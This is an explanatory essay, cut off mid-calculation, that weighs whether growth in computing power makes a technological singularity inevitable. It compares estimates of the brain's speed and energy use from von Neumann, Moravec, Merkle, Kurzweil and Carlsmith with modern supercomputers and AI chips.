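# Is human intelligence only a matter of computing power? The brain, its energy use and the case against an inevitable singularity

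## What is claimed and how it is measured

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer foresee or steer events. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s. Many who expect a singularity argue that minds differ in how much they compute and that machines compute more every year, so machines will overtake people and then pull further ahead ever faster. Critics reply that comparing computing power misses how the brain works, and they often point to how little energy it needs.

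The human brain runs on about 20 watts. In *Brain power*, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian (2021) noted that the computer he was typing on needed 80. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, give a lower estimate of 12 watts for the brain. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, at about 824 megawatts in November 2026, and the largest site at about 1,037. These are estimates of how much power the computing hardware could draw, and actual use may be lower. Abilene's capacity equals the power use of about 41 million brains at 20 watts each.

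Such numbers are not enough to show whether machines can match the brain. People may conclude from the brain's low power use that machines are millions of times worse at thinking and will never catch up, or from the size of a data centre that machines are bound to win. But megawatts measure only the power a data centre draws, not how much computation it does or what that computation achieves. A data centre is also not one mind, since, as Epoch AI points out, a site can run many workloads in parallel and divide its machines among many users.

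### Good's argument and Vinge's word

The statistician I. J. Good set out the classic version of this reasoning in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Later writers take this to mean that each generation of machines designs a better one, faster. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Such a machine is now usually called a superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual work.

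Computing power appears nowhere in those steps. Good believed that the designers would first need to understand more about the brain or about thought, and he expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. His premises imply better machines but don't guarantee that progress will accelerate. If improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out, each generation could take longer than the one before. Later authors examined this possibility with formal models.

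In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) gave the singularity its popular name and linked it to computer hardware. He chose the name because the event would be a point where "our models must be discarded". He noted that John von Neumann had used the word earlier, in a conversation reported by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, to describe progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann was still referring to ordinary technical progress, whereas he himself saw the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as the essence of the event. He described four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He wrote that the first three depend largely on better hardware,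 and because hardware had improved steadily for decades, he expected the event within thirty years.

People have used the term more loosely since then. Stiefel and Coggan use it for a time when people could upload their brains and live forever in a computer. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was already in the singularity and that he saw one continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Neither use matches Vinge's, in which superhuman intelligence arrives and the old models of the world stop working.

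### Three claims in one argument

The popular argument combines three claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. The one-scale claim is that all minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, with a mouse below a chimpanzee, a chimpanzee below a person, and room for minds above ours. The computing-power claim is that how much a mind computes determines its place on that scale. The inevitability claim is that growth in computing power must therefore lead to a singularity.

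If the one-scale claim is false and intelligence is a bundle of abilities with no common measure, a singularity could still follow, because Good's reasoning depends on only one ability, the design of machines. A system that designed machines better than any engineer might still start an intelligence explosion, even if it were very bad at raising a child. The computing-power claim would need rewording, since there would be no single scale of intelligence, but it could still be true in substance, because each ability might grow separately with computation.

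Vinge himself offered a counterexample to the computing-power claim. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. He evidently thought it would not, though he suggested that clever rewiring might change the result. If so, dogs and people could still belong on one scale, with their places depending on how their minds are organised. Even the inevitability claim could hold if cheap computing let engineers try many designs until they found wiring that worked.

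Intelligence could also lie on one scale, with computation determining position on it, without a singularity ever occurring. Manufacturers might run out of ways to make computers faster, the computation needed for each further step might grow beyond what anyone could pay for, or governments might forbid the largest machines. Showing that intelligence has several independent parts therefore does not refute the inevitability claim, and showing that chips are about to stop improving does not refute the one-scale claim.

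### Operations, joules and watts

Most of the quantitative dispute uses a few units. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A joule is roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, and a watt is one joule per second, so a brain at 20 watts uses 20 joules every second. A megawatt is a million watts. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of a thousand. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown by one order of magnitude in a little under two years.

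Speed divided by power gives operations per joule, because the seconds cancel. LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, took first place in June 2026 in the ranking by TOP500 (2026), which lists the world's fastest machines. It performed 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s and drew 42.22 megawatts, or 4.222 × 10^7 watts:

2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s ÷ 4.222 × 10^7 W ≈ 5.2 × 10^10 FLOP per joule

That is about 52 billion operations per joule. The most efficient machine on the June list, a much smaller one in Toulouse, reached about 73 billion, according to TOP500.

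Calculating a brain's operations per joule in the same way requires knowing its speed, which nobody has measured. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. At 20 watts, that gives 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, about a thousand times LineShine's figure. Advait Madhavan of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quoted by IFLScience, credited the brain with the equivalent of 10^18 operations a second, which raises the advantage to about a million times. Both calculations use 20 watts, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed speed.

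A computer's measured speed depends on the benchmark. LineShine's score of 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s comes from solving a very large set of linear equations. On a second benchmark, which depends more heavily on fetching data from memory, it scores 2.2 × 10^16, a hundredth as much. On a third, which allows numbers with fewer digits for much of the work, it reaches 7.92 × 10^18. The highest score is 360 times the lowest, on the same hardware. A brain is even harder to rate because its cells do not in any obvious way add or multiply decimal numbers, and Stiefel and Coggan warn that measuring its speed in FLOP/s may simply be a mistake.

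### Impossible, not near or not inevitable

Someone who rejects the popular argument may conclude that a singularity is impossible, that it is not near, or that it is not inevitable. The first conclusion implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other, because a singularity might be centuries away and still certain to happen, or a few years away but avoidable.

To show that a singularity is impossible, a critic has to find a barrier that no future machine could pass, such as a law of physics or a proof that machines can never have some ability the process requires. Vinge granted that a singularity might never come if the arguments against machine minds by the physicist Roger Penrose or the philosopher John Searle were valid. The energy use of present chips is not such a barrier, because the brain is a physical system that sustains human thought on 20 watts, which shows that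 physics allows thought at that level with little power. The brain's example doesn't show whether intelligence far above the human level is possible, or whether machines could reach it through a runaway process.

A claim that the singularity is not near always depends on a date and a technology. The relevant evidence includes the efficiency of current chips, the electricity a country can supply, how fast both are growing, and the tasks current systems can already do. Stiefel and Coggan argue that the singularity is not near because a superintelligence built on present semiconductor technology would need far more energy than is available, though they say they do not think one is impossible in principle. Such evidence goes out of date, and Frontier in Tennessee, the fastest supercomputer when they wrote, had fallen to third place by June 2026. Missed predictions are also evidence, but only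 about timetables. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event he predicted came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that has not yet closed.

The claim that a singularity is not inevitable is the most modest of these conclusions and the easiest to defend, because it requires only one realistic course of events without a singularity. Vinge rejected it, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that every advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. This is a claim about governments and firms, and the evidence for or against it is whether they have ever held back from a technology that promised them an advantage.

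Vinge described a technical reason the singularity might not happen. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, he wrote, hardware might level off before it matched the brain, because engineers would be unable to automate increasingly complex design work. He expected the levelling to show in the early 2000s. The recent growth of data centres is weak evidence about whether hardware is levelling off, since a larger site may reflect more money and electricity as well as better chips.

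### Simulating a brain and doing what a brain does

Simulating a brain means reproducing its parts and signals in a computer, which can take far more computation than performing the same tasks by other means. A processor multiplies two eight-digit numbers in a single operation, while a person with a pencil needs minutes and the activity of billions of neurons. Stiefel and Coggan report that the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to reconstruct a mouse brain in software, needed about 1.46 × 10^15 FLOP/s for more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in a circuit of ten million neurons. That is some 4 × 10^19 operations for a circuit with a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain. Simulating the person's brain as they multiply the two numbers would therefore take vastly more computation than multiplying them directly.

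Simulation is still attractive because it might succeed without a theory of intelligence. A sufficiently accurate copy of the brain's parts should behave like the whole brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a roadmap for this approach. Stiefel and Coggan use "emulation" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean an imitation that leaves out the precise biological detail.

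Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is an estimate of the computing power needed to perform the tasks a brain performs. Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but they presume that it would have to carry out the same amount of computation, and they rule out clever programming as a shortcut. If they are right, the distinction between performing the brain's tasks and reproducing its computation loses most of its practical importance, because both would take about the same amount of computation. They compare this to an ox and a car, which work differently but must do the same amount of work to pull a cart a given distance.

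The comparison is doubtful because no known law fixes the number of operations needed for an intellectual task, whereas physics does fix the work needed to pull the cart. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, one can read from the top, which may take a million comparisons, or open the list in the middle and keep halving what remains, which takes about twenty. But looking up names and multiplying are easy cases, with short procedures that people understand completely. Conversation, judgement and scientific research may or may not have short procedures too. Engineers can test this by building systems that do these things and counting the operations.

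A speed for the brain in FLOP/s is therefore ambiguous without a statement of what the operations are supposed to achieve. An appendix to Carlsmith (2020) discusses this problem, with separate treatments of the case where any program is acceptable and the case where the program must resemble a brain.

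## 1958 to 2008: How the brain was given a computing speed and the singularity a date

John von Neumann compared brains and computers in *The Computer and the Brain*, an unfinished set of lectures that came out in 1958, a year after his death. He began by treating a neuron, or nerve cell, as a switch, because it either sends a pulse along its fibre or does not. He compared neurons with vacuum tubes, the switches of early computers, and with transistors, which were starting to replace tubes.

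Von Neumann estimated that the artificial parts were 10^4 to 10^5 times faster than neurons. A neuron needs about 15 thousandths of a second to recover fully after a pulse, whereas a vacuum tube or transistor was ready again within a millionth of a second. But he estimated that the artificial parts used 10^8 to 10^9 times as much power as neurons. He took the brain to run on about 10 watts shared among some 10^10 neurons, or a billionth of a watt each, while a vacuum tube used 5 to 10 watts and a transistor perhaps a tenth of a watt.

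Dividing the brain's lead in energy by the machines' lead in speed shows that, for the same power, neurons could perform about ten thousand times as many actions a second as the artificial parts of the 1950s. Von Neumann warned that this figure was crude, because many slow parts working side by side cannot always replace a few fast ones. Some steps of a calculation need the results of earlier steps. He also doubted that a neuron was a simple switch. A neuron with hundreds of synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other, might respond to the arrangement of the incoming pulses as well as to their number.

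His figures imply that the whole brain could send at most about 7 × 10^11 pulses a second. Because a pulse is not equivalent to a computer instruction, converting between them required some part of the brain whose job a computer could already do.

### From the retina to the whole brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) described its output as a million nerve fibres, each reporting whether there is an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina seemed to process about ten such images a second. Robot vision programs did a similar job, and they needed about 100 instructions for each detection. An instruction is one elementary step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory, and engineers at the time rated computers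 in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The estimate then takes three multiplications:

10^6 detections per image × 10 images a second = 10^7 detections a second

10^7 detections a second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

10^9 instructions a second × 10^5 = 10^14 instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS

The factor of 10^5 in the last line is the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's. The first two lines rest on anatomy and working programs, but the third assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic millimetre of retina. By Moravec's figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count instead would give a factor of only 1,000 and bring the total down to 10^12. He preferred volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Their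 size is a reason to expect each one to do more computing, but it doesn't show how much more.

The result works out to about 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He was estimating what very efficient programs would need to reproduce the combined work of groups of about a thousand neurons. Like Carlsmith's 10^15, his figure is therefore an estimate of the computing power needed to perform the brain's tasks, not to simulate its cells.

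Moravec's figure had grown a hundredfold over the years because he changed his method, which gives some idea of how uncertain each estimate was. Moravec (2004) recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the early 1970s he counted switching operations in the brain and arrived at about 10^12 a second. Colleagues found this horribly pessimistic, because their computers performed 10^6. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing machines were fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. In the mid-1980s Moravec switched to the retina, scaled it up by neuron count and got 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead and got 10^14.

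### Minds and machines on one chart

*Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers* (1998), a chart from Moravec's book *Robot*, plots animals, people and computers by processing speed on the vertical axis and memory on the horizontal. Each division on either axis is a factor of a thousand. Moravec rated each entity by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour. A 100-MIPS robot, such as the computer-driven van Navlab, rated level with a housefly, which has 100,000 neurons. A person rated a million times higher, at 100 million MIPS.

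In the accompanying chapter, *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) estimated a person's memory at 100 million megabytes by allowing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. That makes one megabyte per MIPS, also the usual ratio in computers, and he took the agreement as support for his estimates of both memory and speed. If this ratio holds, most entries on the chart lie near a diagonal line, and the second axis adds little information. The chart then combines the claim that minds can be ranked on one scale with the claim that intelligence is a matter of computing power, since a mind's rank depends on the size of the computer needed to imitate it.

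Moravec thought that a computer and a human brain with equal ratings would still differ in ability. A person doing arithmetic by hand completes less than one instruction a second, so the computer could imitate the brain but not the other way round. He also pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement and social interaction on the peaks, and computing power as a flood rising over it. In this picture, machines would overtake people at different times in different kinds of work, but the timing would depend only on computing power.

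Moravec tested his estimate of 100 million MIPS for a whole brain against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a hundredth or a third would have sounded plausible too, so the comparison was weak support for the estimate.

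In 2009 the chess program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires against strong human players while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. Better programming had made most of Deep Blue's computation unnecessary. The speed of the first machine to match a person at a task therefore shows only how much computation is enough with the programs of the day, which may be far more than the task needs.

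### A limit from the brain's energy

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, used a different method to estimate the brain's computing speed. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) divided the brain's power use by the energy of one signalling step. He estimated that the brain draws about 25 watts, but reduced this to 10 because he assumed that much of the power does no useful computing.

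His signalling step is the jump of a nerve impulse along a fibre wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulating sheath with a gap about every millimetre. The impulse jumps from gap to gap. Each jump discharges the membrane, which then has to recharge, so the membrane behaves like a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge. Merkle put the capacitance of a small gap and the insulated stretch beside it at 9 × 10^-13 farads and the voltage at 0.11 volts. The energy stored in a capacitor is half the capacitance times the square of the voltage:

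½ × 9 × 10^-13 F × (0.11 V)² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules

10 W ÷ 5 × 10^-15 J = 2 × 10^15 jumps a second

Merkle needed the distance between synapses to convert jumps into synapse operations. People can recognise an image in about a tenth of a second, which leaves time for at most 100 synapses at a millisecond each, and the signal probably travels about 100 millimetres in that time. That is roughly one synapse per millimetre, so one jump corresponds to about one synapse operation.

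The answer is an upper limit, because thicker fibres and fibres without myelin use more energy per impulse, so a real brain could send fewer impulses. It is also a limit on signals, and how much computing each signal does remains open. Merkle's own version of the retina calculation gave only 10^12 to 10^14 operations a second, while multiplying the number of synapses by their average firing rate gave 10^16. He concluded that the brain's raw power lay between 10^13 and 10^16, a thousandfold range. In an online posting of June 1989, Merkle (1989) quoted a correspondent, Thomas Donaldson, who said he might doubt the figure by a factor of ten but called that trivia and wanted to know what the estimate signified in the first place. Merkle granted in his article that the software "remains a major challenge", though he was sure people would eventually write it.

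### How the numbers became dates

Moravec turned his estimate into a date by following the price of computing. Supercomputers of the late 1990s reached a few million MIPS, and he expected their successors to exceed his estimate within a decade. But he doubted anyone would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their hardware cost about $1,000.

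In a summary of his book chapter, *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) reported that computing power had doubled every two years until the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. Personal computers had just passed 100 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS would require a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings. That would take 20 years at the fastest of those rates and 30 years at 18 months a doubling. He forecast that suitable machines would arrive in the 2020s. Engineers had warned in the 1970s and again in 1996 that progress in chips was about to end, but Moravec answered that the industry had solved such problems whenever the financial incentive was strong enough.

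The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the extrapolation. In an Edge interview, *The Singularity*, he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He also said that it has a hundred trillion connections all working at once, which implies 200 calculations a second for each. In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he settled on 10^16 and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2020.

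That date was for matching one brain. The singularity came later, and the research group AI Impacts (2015) reconstructed how he dated it in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. In the early 2030s, Kurzweil assumed, $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations a second and the world would spend about 10^12 dollars a year on computing. The new hardware made in one year would then provide

(10^12 ÷ 10^3) × 10^17 = 10^26 calculations a second

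which is also his figure for all living people together, at 10^16 each for ten billion people. By the mid-2040s $1,000 alone would buy 10^26. A year's production would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and Kurzweil thought this profound enough to call a singularity. He named 2045.

AI Impacts could not see why a billion was the right multiple, or why matching all of humanity in the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. The arithmetic also doesn't show that any amount of hardware would lead to machines that improve themselves, as Good and Vinge had described. Even if every hardware figure is correct, the choice of 2045 therefore depends on a judgement about what would count as transformative.

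It also depends on growth that keeps getting faster. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 calculations a second for the same money takes about 30 doublings. To fit between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, each doubling would have to take only five or six months. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) gives the recent pace as one doubling about every sixteen months. At that pace, 30 doublings take 40 years, which would move the milestone from the 2040s to the 2070s.

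Kurzweil nevertheless writes in the 2024 book that the world has "kept on schedule for the Singularity". He still expects that by 2029 a machine will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person by exchanging text messages, and he still places the singularity around 2045. The event he describes differs from Vinge's. People would connect the outer layers of their brains to computers elsewhere and extend their own minds "many millions-fold". By his figures, and with a doubling every sixteen months, $1,000 in 2045 would buy the equivalent of about 4,600 brains, so extending one mind a millionfold would cost roughly $200,000 unless progress sped up.

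Kurzweil's confidence comes from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design, so computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, and when one technology reaches its limits another takes over. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he traces the trend from 0.000007 calculations a second per dollar in 1939 to half a trillion. The trend deserves some weight because it has lasted through relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, but it is a pattern in past prices, and nothing in physics guarantees a successor each time a technology reaches its limits. The physicist Theodore Modis objected that real growth processes start like exponentials and then flatten. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) attacked the habit of following exponential growth to its logical conclusion.

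Kurzweil's dated forecasts have been less accurate for anything other than the price of computing. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, he claimed in 2009 that by 2024 technology could restore him to a biological age of forty. The German magazine Computerwoche lists his forecast that computers would simulate the entire human brain by 2025, but nobody has yet built a simulation that behaves like a brain. Despite these failures, *The Prophet*, The New Republic's review of his 2024 book, found him even more confident than in 2005.

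### Whether the program follows the hardware

The psychologist Steven Pinker replied to all such forecasts in June 2008, in a special issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* on the singularity. He saw not the slightest reason to believe in a singularity. He wrote that being able to imagine a future is no evidence that it will come, and gave the domed cities and jet-pack commuting imagined in his childhood as examples. He also wrote that sheer processing power is no "pixie dust" that magically solves every problem.

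Pinker objected that speed alone does not give a computer ability. A computer does only what its program makes it do, and a faster computer with the wrong program reaches the wrong answer sooner. McCarthy had similarly argued since the 1970s that AI had enough hardware but lacked ideas. If they were right, knowing when hardware will match the brain is almost no help in predicting when machines will think, because the missing program might be written decades later or never.

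Kurzweil accepted that a program was necessary. He wrote in 2005 that computing capacity was "necessary but not sufficient" and that understanding the brain's organisation was even more critical. He expected that understanding to arrive in time because the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year, and because researchers quickly turned such data into working models. AI Impacts noted that he never compared this progress with that of hardware or expressed it in years. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil had confused collecting data with gaining insight. Linden argued that data might grow exponentially while insight grew only steadily, as had happened with genome sequencing.

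Moravec drew a different argument from the history of his own field. From 1960 to 1990 the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, because budgets shrank as fast as computers became cheaper, and progress was slow. When the power began to double every year after 1990, programs started to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles over long distances. He also explained how speed could help produce the program. At 1 MIPS programmers had to handcraft every step, but at 100 MIPS a program had so many adjustable settings that automatic learning tuned them better than people could. Programs for reading printed text had gone through this change within about a decade.

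This is a better answer to Pinker than Kurzweil's, because it does not require anyone to understand the brain first. If a computer can adjust its own settings by learning from examples, more computing power can make up for some of the missing program, but people still have to invent the learning method and supply the examples. Moravec's history doesn't prove that hardware caused the progress. Researchers in the 1990s also had more money, more data and better methods, and his main exception, computer chess, suited fast searching unusually well.

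### Checking the forecasts

The supercomputer forecast came true on time. In June 2008, the month of Pinker's reply, the American supercomputer Roadrunner topped the world ranking with just over 10^15 FLOP/s, ten times Moravec's estimate for the brain. Roadrunner did not think, but this is a poor test of Moravec's view because he had said that nobody would use such machines to imitate a person.

A single chip took longer to reach Moravec's figure. Nvidia's V100 of 2017 was one of the first to pass it. By the company's specifications, it could do 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s on the short, 16-bit numbers that AI programs use. On the same kind of arithmetic, the H100 of 2022 reached 9.9 × 10^14, almost the 10^15 that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough, and its successor, the B200, reached about 2.25 × 10^15. All three are accelerators, chips that do many multiplications and additions at once.

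In May 2017, the month Nvidia announced the V100, the program AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked Go player. Other programs could label photographs and translate text passably, but none could hold a conversation on whatever subject a person raised. In November 2022, some months after Nvidia announced the H100, OpenAI released ChatGPT. It could converse, write essays and produce working code, but it still made elementary mistakes and invented facts. Single chips had passed 10^14 operations a second and then reached 10^15 without producing a machine with human abilities.

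Both dates are only a rough test, because companies train such programs on thousands of chips and often need several chips to run a single program. Moravec had foreseen a similar arrangement, in which factories with perhaps a thousand times a robot's computing power would do the training and copy the results into many cheaper machines. Systems released after ChatGPT improved mainly through better training methods and far more computation.

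Moravec's forecast for price has held up well. If half a trillion calculations a second cost one dollar, as Kurzweil writes, then $1,000 buys 5 × 10^14, five times what Moravec thought necessary to match the brain, and well before 2030. That is still only one-twentieth of the 10^16 that Kurzweil had expected $1,000 to buy by around 2020. These comparisons confirm that computing became much cheaper, but they don't settle how fast the brain is. Moravec only partly foresaw how computing would become cheaper. He had expected chips to switch to quantum components, which have not replaced ordinary transistors.

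His ratio of memory to speed no longer holds. The H100 is about ten times faster than his figure for a person, but its 80 gigabytes of memory are less than a thousandth of the 100 million megabytes he assigned to a person. On his chart, a modern accelerator would sit above a person and far to the left, because it has more speed and much less memory. Speed alone is therefore no longer enough to place a machine even roughly on a common scale.

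The energy comparison is closer than von Neumann's ten thousand or the thousandfold gap between Carlsmith's brain and the LineShine supercomputer. The B200 draws up to 1,000 watts, so at full speed it performs

2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s ÷ 1,000 W ≈ 2.3 × 10^12 FLOP per joule

That is more than forty times LineShine's figure, largely because LineShine's benchmark uses much longer numbers. It is also the manufacturer's best case. Real programs leave part of the chip idle while they wait for data, and the figure leaves out the power for cooling and for the rest of the computer. How far the chip falls short of the brain depends on which of the historical estimates one accepts:

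| Estimate of the brain | Method | Operations a second | Operations per joule at 20 watts | Brain's lead over the B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | Switching operations | 10^12 | 5 × 10^10 | None: the chip leads about 45 times |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | None: the chip leads about 4.5 times |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | 5 × 10^12 | About 2 times |
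| Merkle, 1989 | Energy per nerve signal | 2 × 10^15 | 10^14 | About 45 times |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Choice among several estimates | 10^16 | 5 × 10^14 | About 220 times |

The rows count different things, from switching events to program instructions, so the last column cannot show which is more efficient.

In the comments on *Brain efficiency*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, its author argued that hardware was no longer the main obstacle. He estimated that about a thousand graphics processors could already run a thousand copies of a brain-sized network, at roughly a kilowatt each. That is a hundred times the power he allowed for a brain, but he pointed out that electricity costs far less than human labour. He thought people lacked knowledge of the brain's algorithms. He was much more optimistic than Pinker about what would follow once they had it, but he agreed that computing power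 did not supply the program.

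## 2001 to 2022: What the brain's energy pays for

Comparing the operations per joule of a brain and a chip requires knowing the brain's power use as well as its speed, and sources give anything from 10 to 20 watts for that power. Most people who quote 20 watts calculate it from the power use of the whole body. In one version collected on Hypertextbook's *Power of a Human Brain*, an adult uses about 100 watts on average and the brain accounts for a fifth of that. Another version starts from a diet of 2,400 kilocalories a day, or 116 watts, which gives 23 watts for the brain. Someone who burns 1,750 kilocalories a day at complete rest uses about 85 watts, and a fifth of that is 17. For a small person who burns 1,300, the result is just under 13 watts, close to the 12 that Stiefel and Coggan used. These figures differ because the bodies differ, but the assumption that the brain always takes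 exactly a fifth is doubtful.

The brain's use of glucose, its main fuel, gives a more direct answer. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, cites a median of 77 milligrams a minute for young adults. Burning a gram of glucose releases about 15,600 joules:

0.077 g a minute × 15,600 J per gram ÷ 60 seconds ≈ 20 W

Estimates near 10 watts usually exclude part of the brain's power use. Merkle deducted the power that he thought did no useful computing. One could also deduct the heat that cells lose when they turn glucose into ATP, the molecule that powers most of their machinery. According to *Brain Temperature*, a medical review, only about 40 per cent of the energy in glucose goes into making ATP, which would leave 8 of the 20 watts. Some writers just repeat the number. National Geographic's *You're a Dim Bulb* traced it to a remark attributed to the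 French poet Paul Valéry. Using 10 watts instead of 20 changes any comparison with a chip by a factor of two, which is much smaller than the uncertainty about the brain's speed.

### Where the energy goes

A neuron keeps most sodium outside its membrane and most potassium inside. Pumps in the membrane use ATP to maintain this difference, which produces a steady voltage called the resting potential. When the neuron fires, sodium rushes in and a brief electrical pulse, called an action potential or spike, runs along the axon, the cell's output fibre. At each synapse the spike may release a chemical messenger, most often glutamate, which opens channels that let a small current flow in the next cell. The pumps then have to move these charged particles back, and this pumping takes most of the energy a brain uses for signalling.

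Neuroscientists can therefore estimate the energy a signal uses by counting the particles that cross the membrane and converting the count into ATP. In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) did this for rodent grey matter, the tissue that holds most of the brain's cell bodies and synapses. They estimated that spikes used 47 per cent of the energy, the currents that glutamate sets off in receiving cells 34 per cent, resting potentials 13 per cent and recycling glutamate 3 per cent.

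Later measurements changed the ranking of the brain's energy uses. Attwell and Laughlin had assumed that about four times as much sodium enters during a spike as the voltage change requires. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* (2025) reports that the excess is only about 25 per cent, so spikes use much less energy than they had assumed. The early budget also underestimated the energy used by synapses because it set too low a probability that a spike releases any glutamate, as Karbowski (2014) explained in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* gives revised shares of about 50 per cent for currents in receiving cells, 22 per cent for spikes and 20 per cent for resting potentials.

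Lennie's energy budget for the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is quite different because he divided up all the energy, not only the part that supports signalling. Almost half goes to work unrelated to signalling, such as moving materials around inside the cell. Maintaining resting potentials takes 28 per cent in neurons and another 10 per cent in glia, the cells that support neurons. Only 13 per cent is left for pumping ions after spikes, including the pumping needed after the currents that each spike causes at synapses. He estimates that a spike in a human neuron uses 3.3 times as much energy as one in a rat neuron, because the human cell has longer fibres and more synapses.

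In *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, Levy and Calvert (2020) separated the energy neurons use to compute from the energy they use to communicate. Computation here mainly means combining a neuron's inputs. Communication includes the energy for spikes and everything else needed to get the result to distant cells. They estimated that computation in the whole cortex uses 0.2 watts and communication more than 20 times as much, and they raised the ratio to 35 in the version published in 2021.

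Levy and Calvert's result shows that the brain uses far more energy to move information than to process it at each cell. Computer engineers face the same problem, since fetching a number from memory often takes more energy than multiplying it. The result doesn't show that thought needs only a fraction of a watt, because the ratio depends on how Levy and Calvert separated processing from communication, and a neuron that combined its inputs without signalling to any other cell would contribute nothing.

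Mental effort adds little to the brain's energy use. Measuring ATP directly in a living human brain would be highly invasive, so Sharna Jamadar's laboratory reviewed scans of glucose use and blood flow instead. As Quanta Magazine reported in *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), a brain working on a demanding task used only about 5 per cent more energy than a resting one. For a brain running at 20 watts, that is one extra watt. A resting brain still regulates the body, recalls the past and plans ahead, so the extra watt is the energy added by the task, not the total energy used for thinking. Someone proving a theorem uses nearly the same amount of energy as someone daydreaming, so a brain's power use is almost no guide to the quality of its thoughts.

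### From energy to firing rates

Lennie used his budget to work out how often human neurons can afford to fire. The cortex uses about 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP a minute. Drugs that stop the pumps cut the brain's energy use by about half, so pumping accounts for some 1.7 × 10^21. Resting potentials need 1.3 × 10^21 of that, which leaves about 3.9 × 10^20 for spikes. Lennie counted 1.9 × 10^10 neurons in the cortex and 2.2 × 10^9 molecules of ATP for the pumping after each spike:

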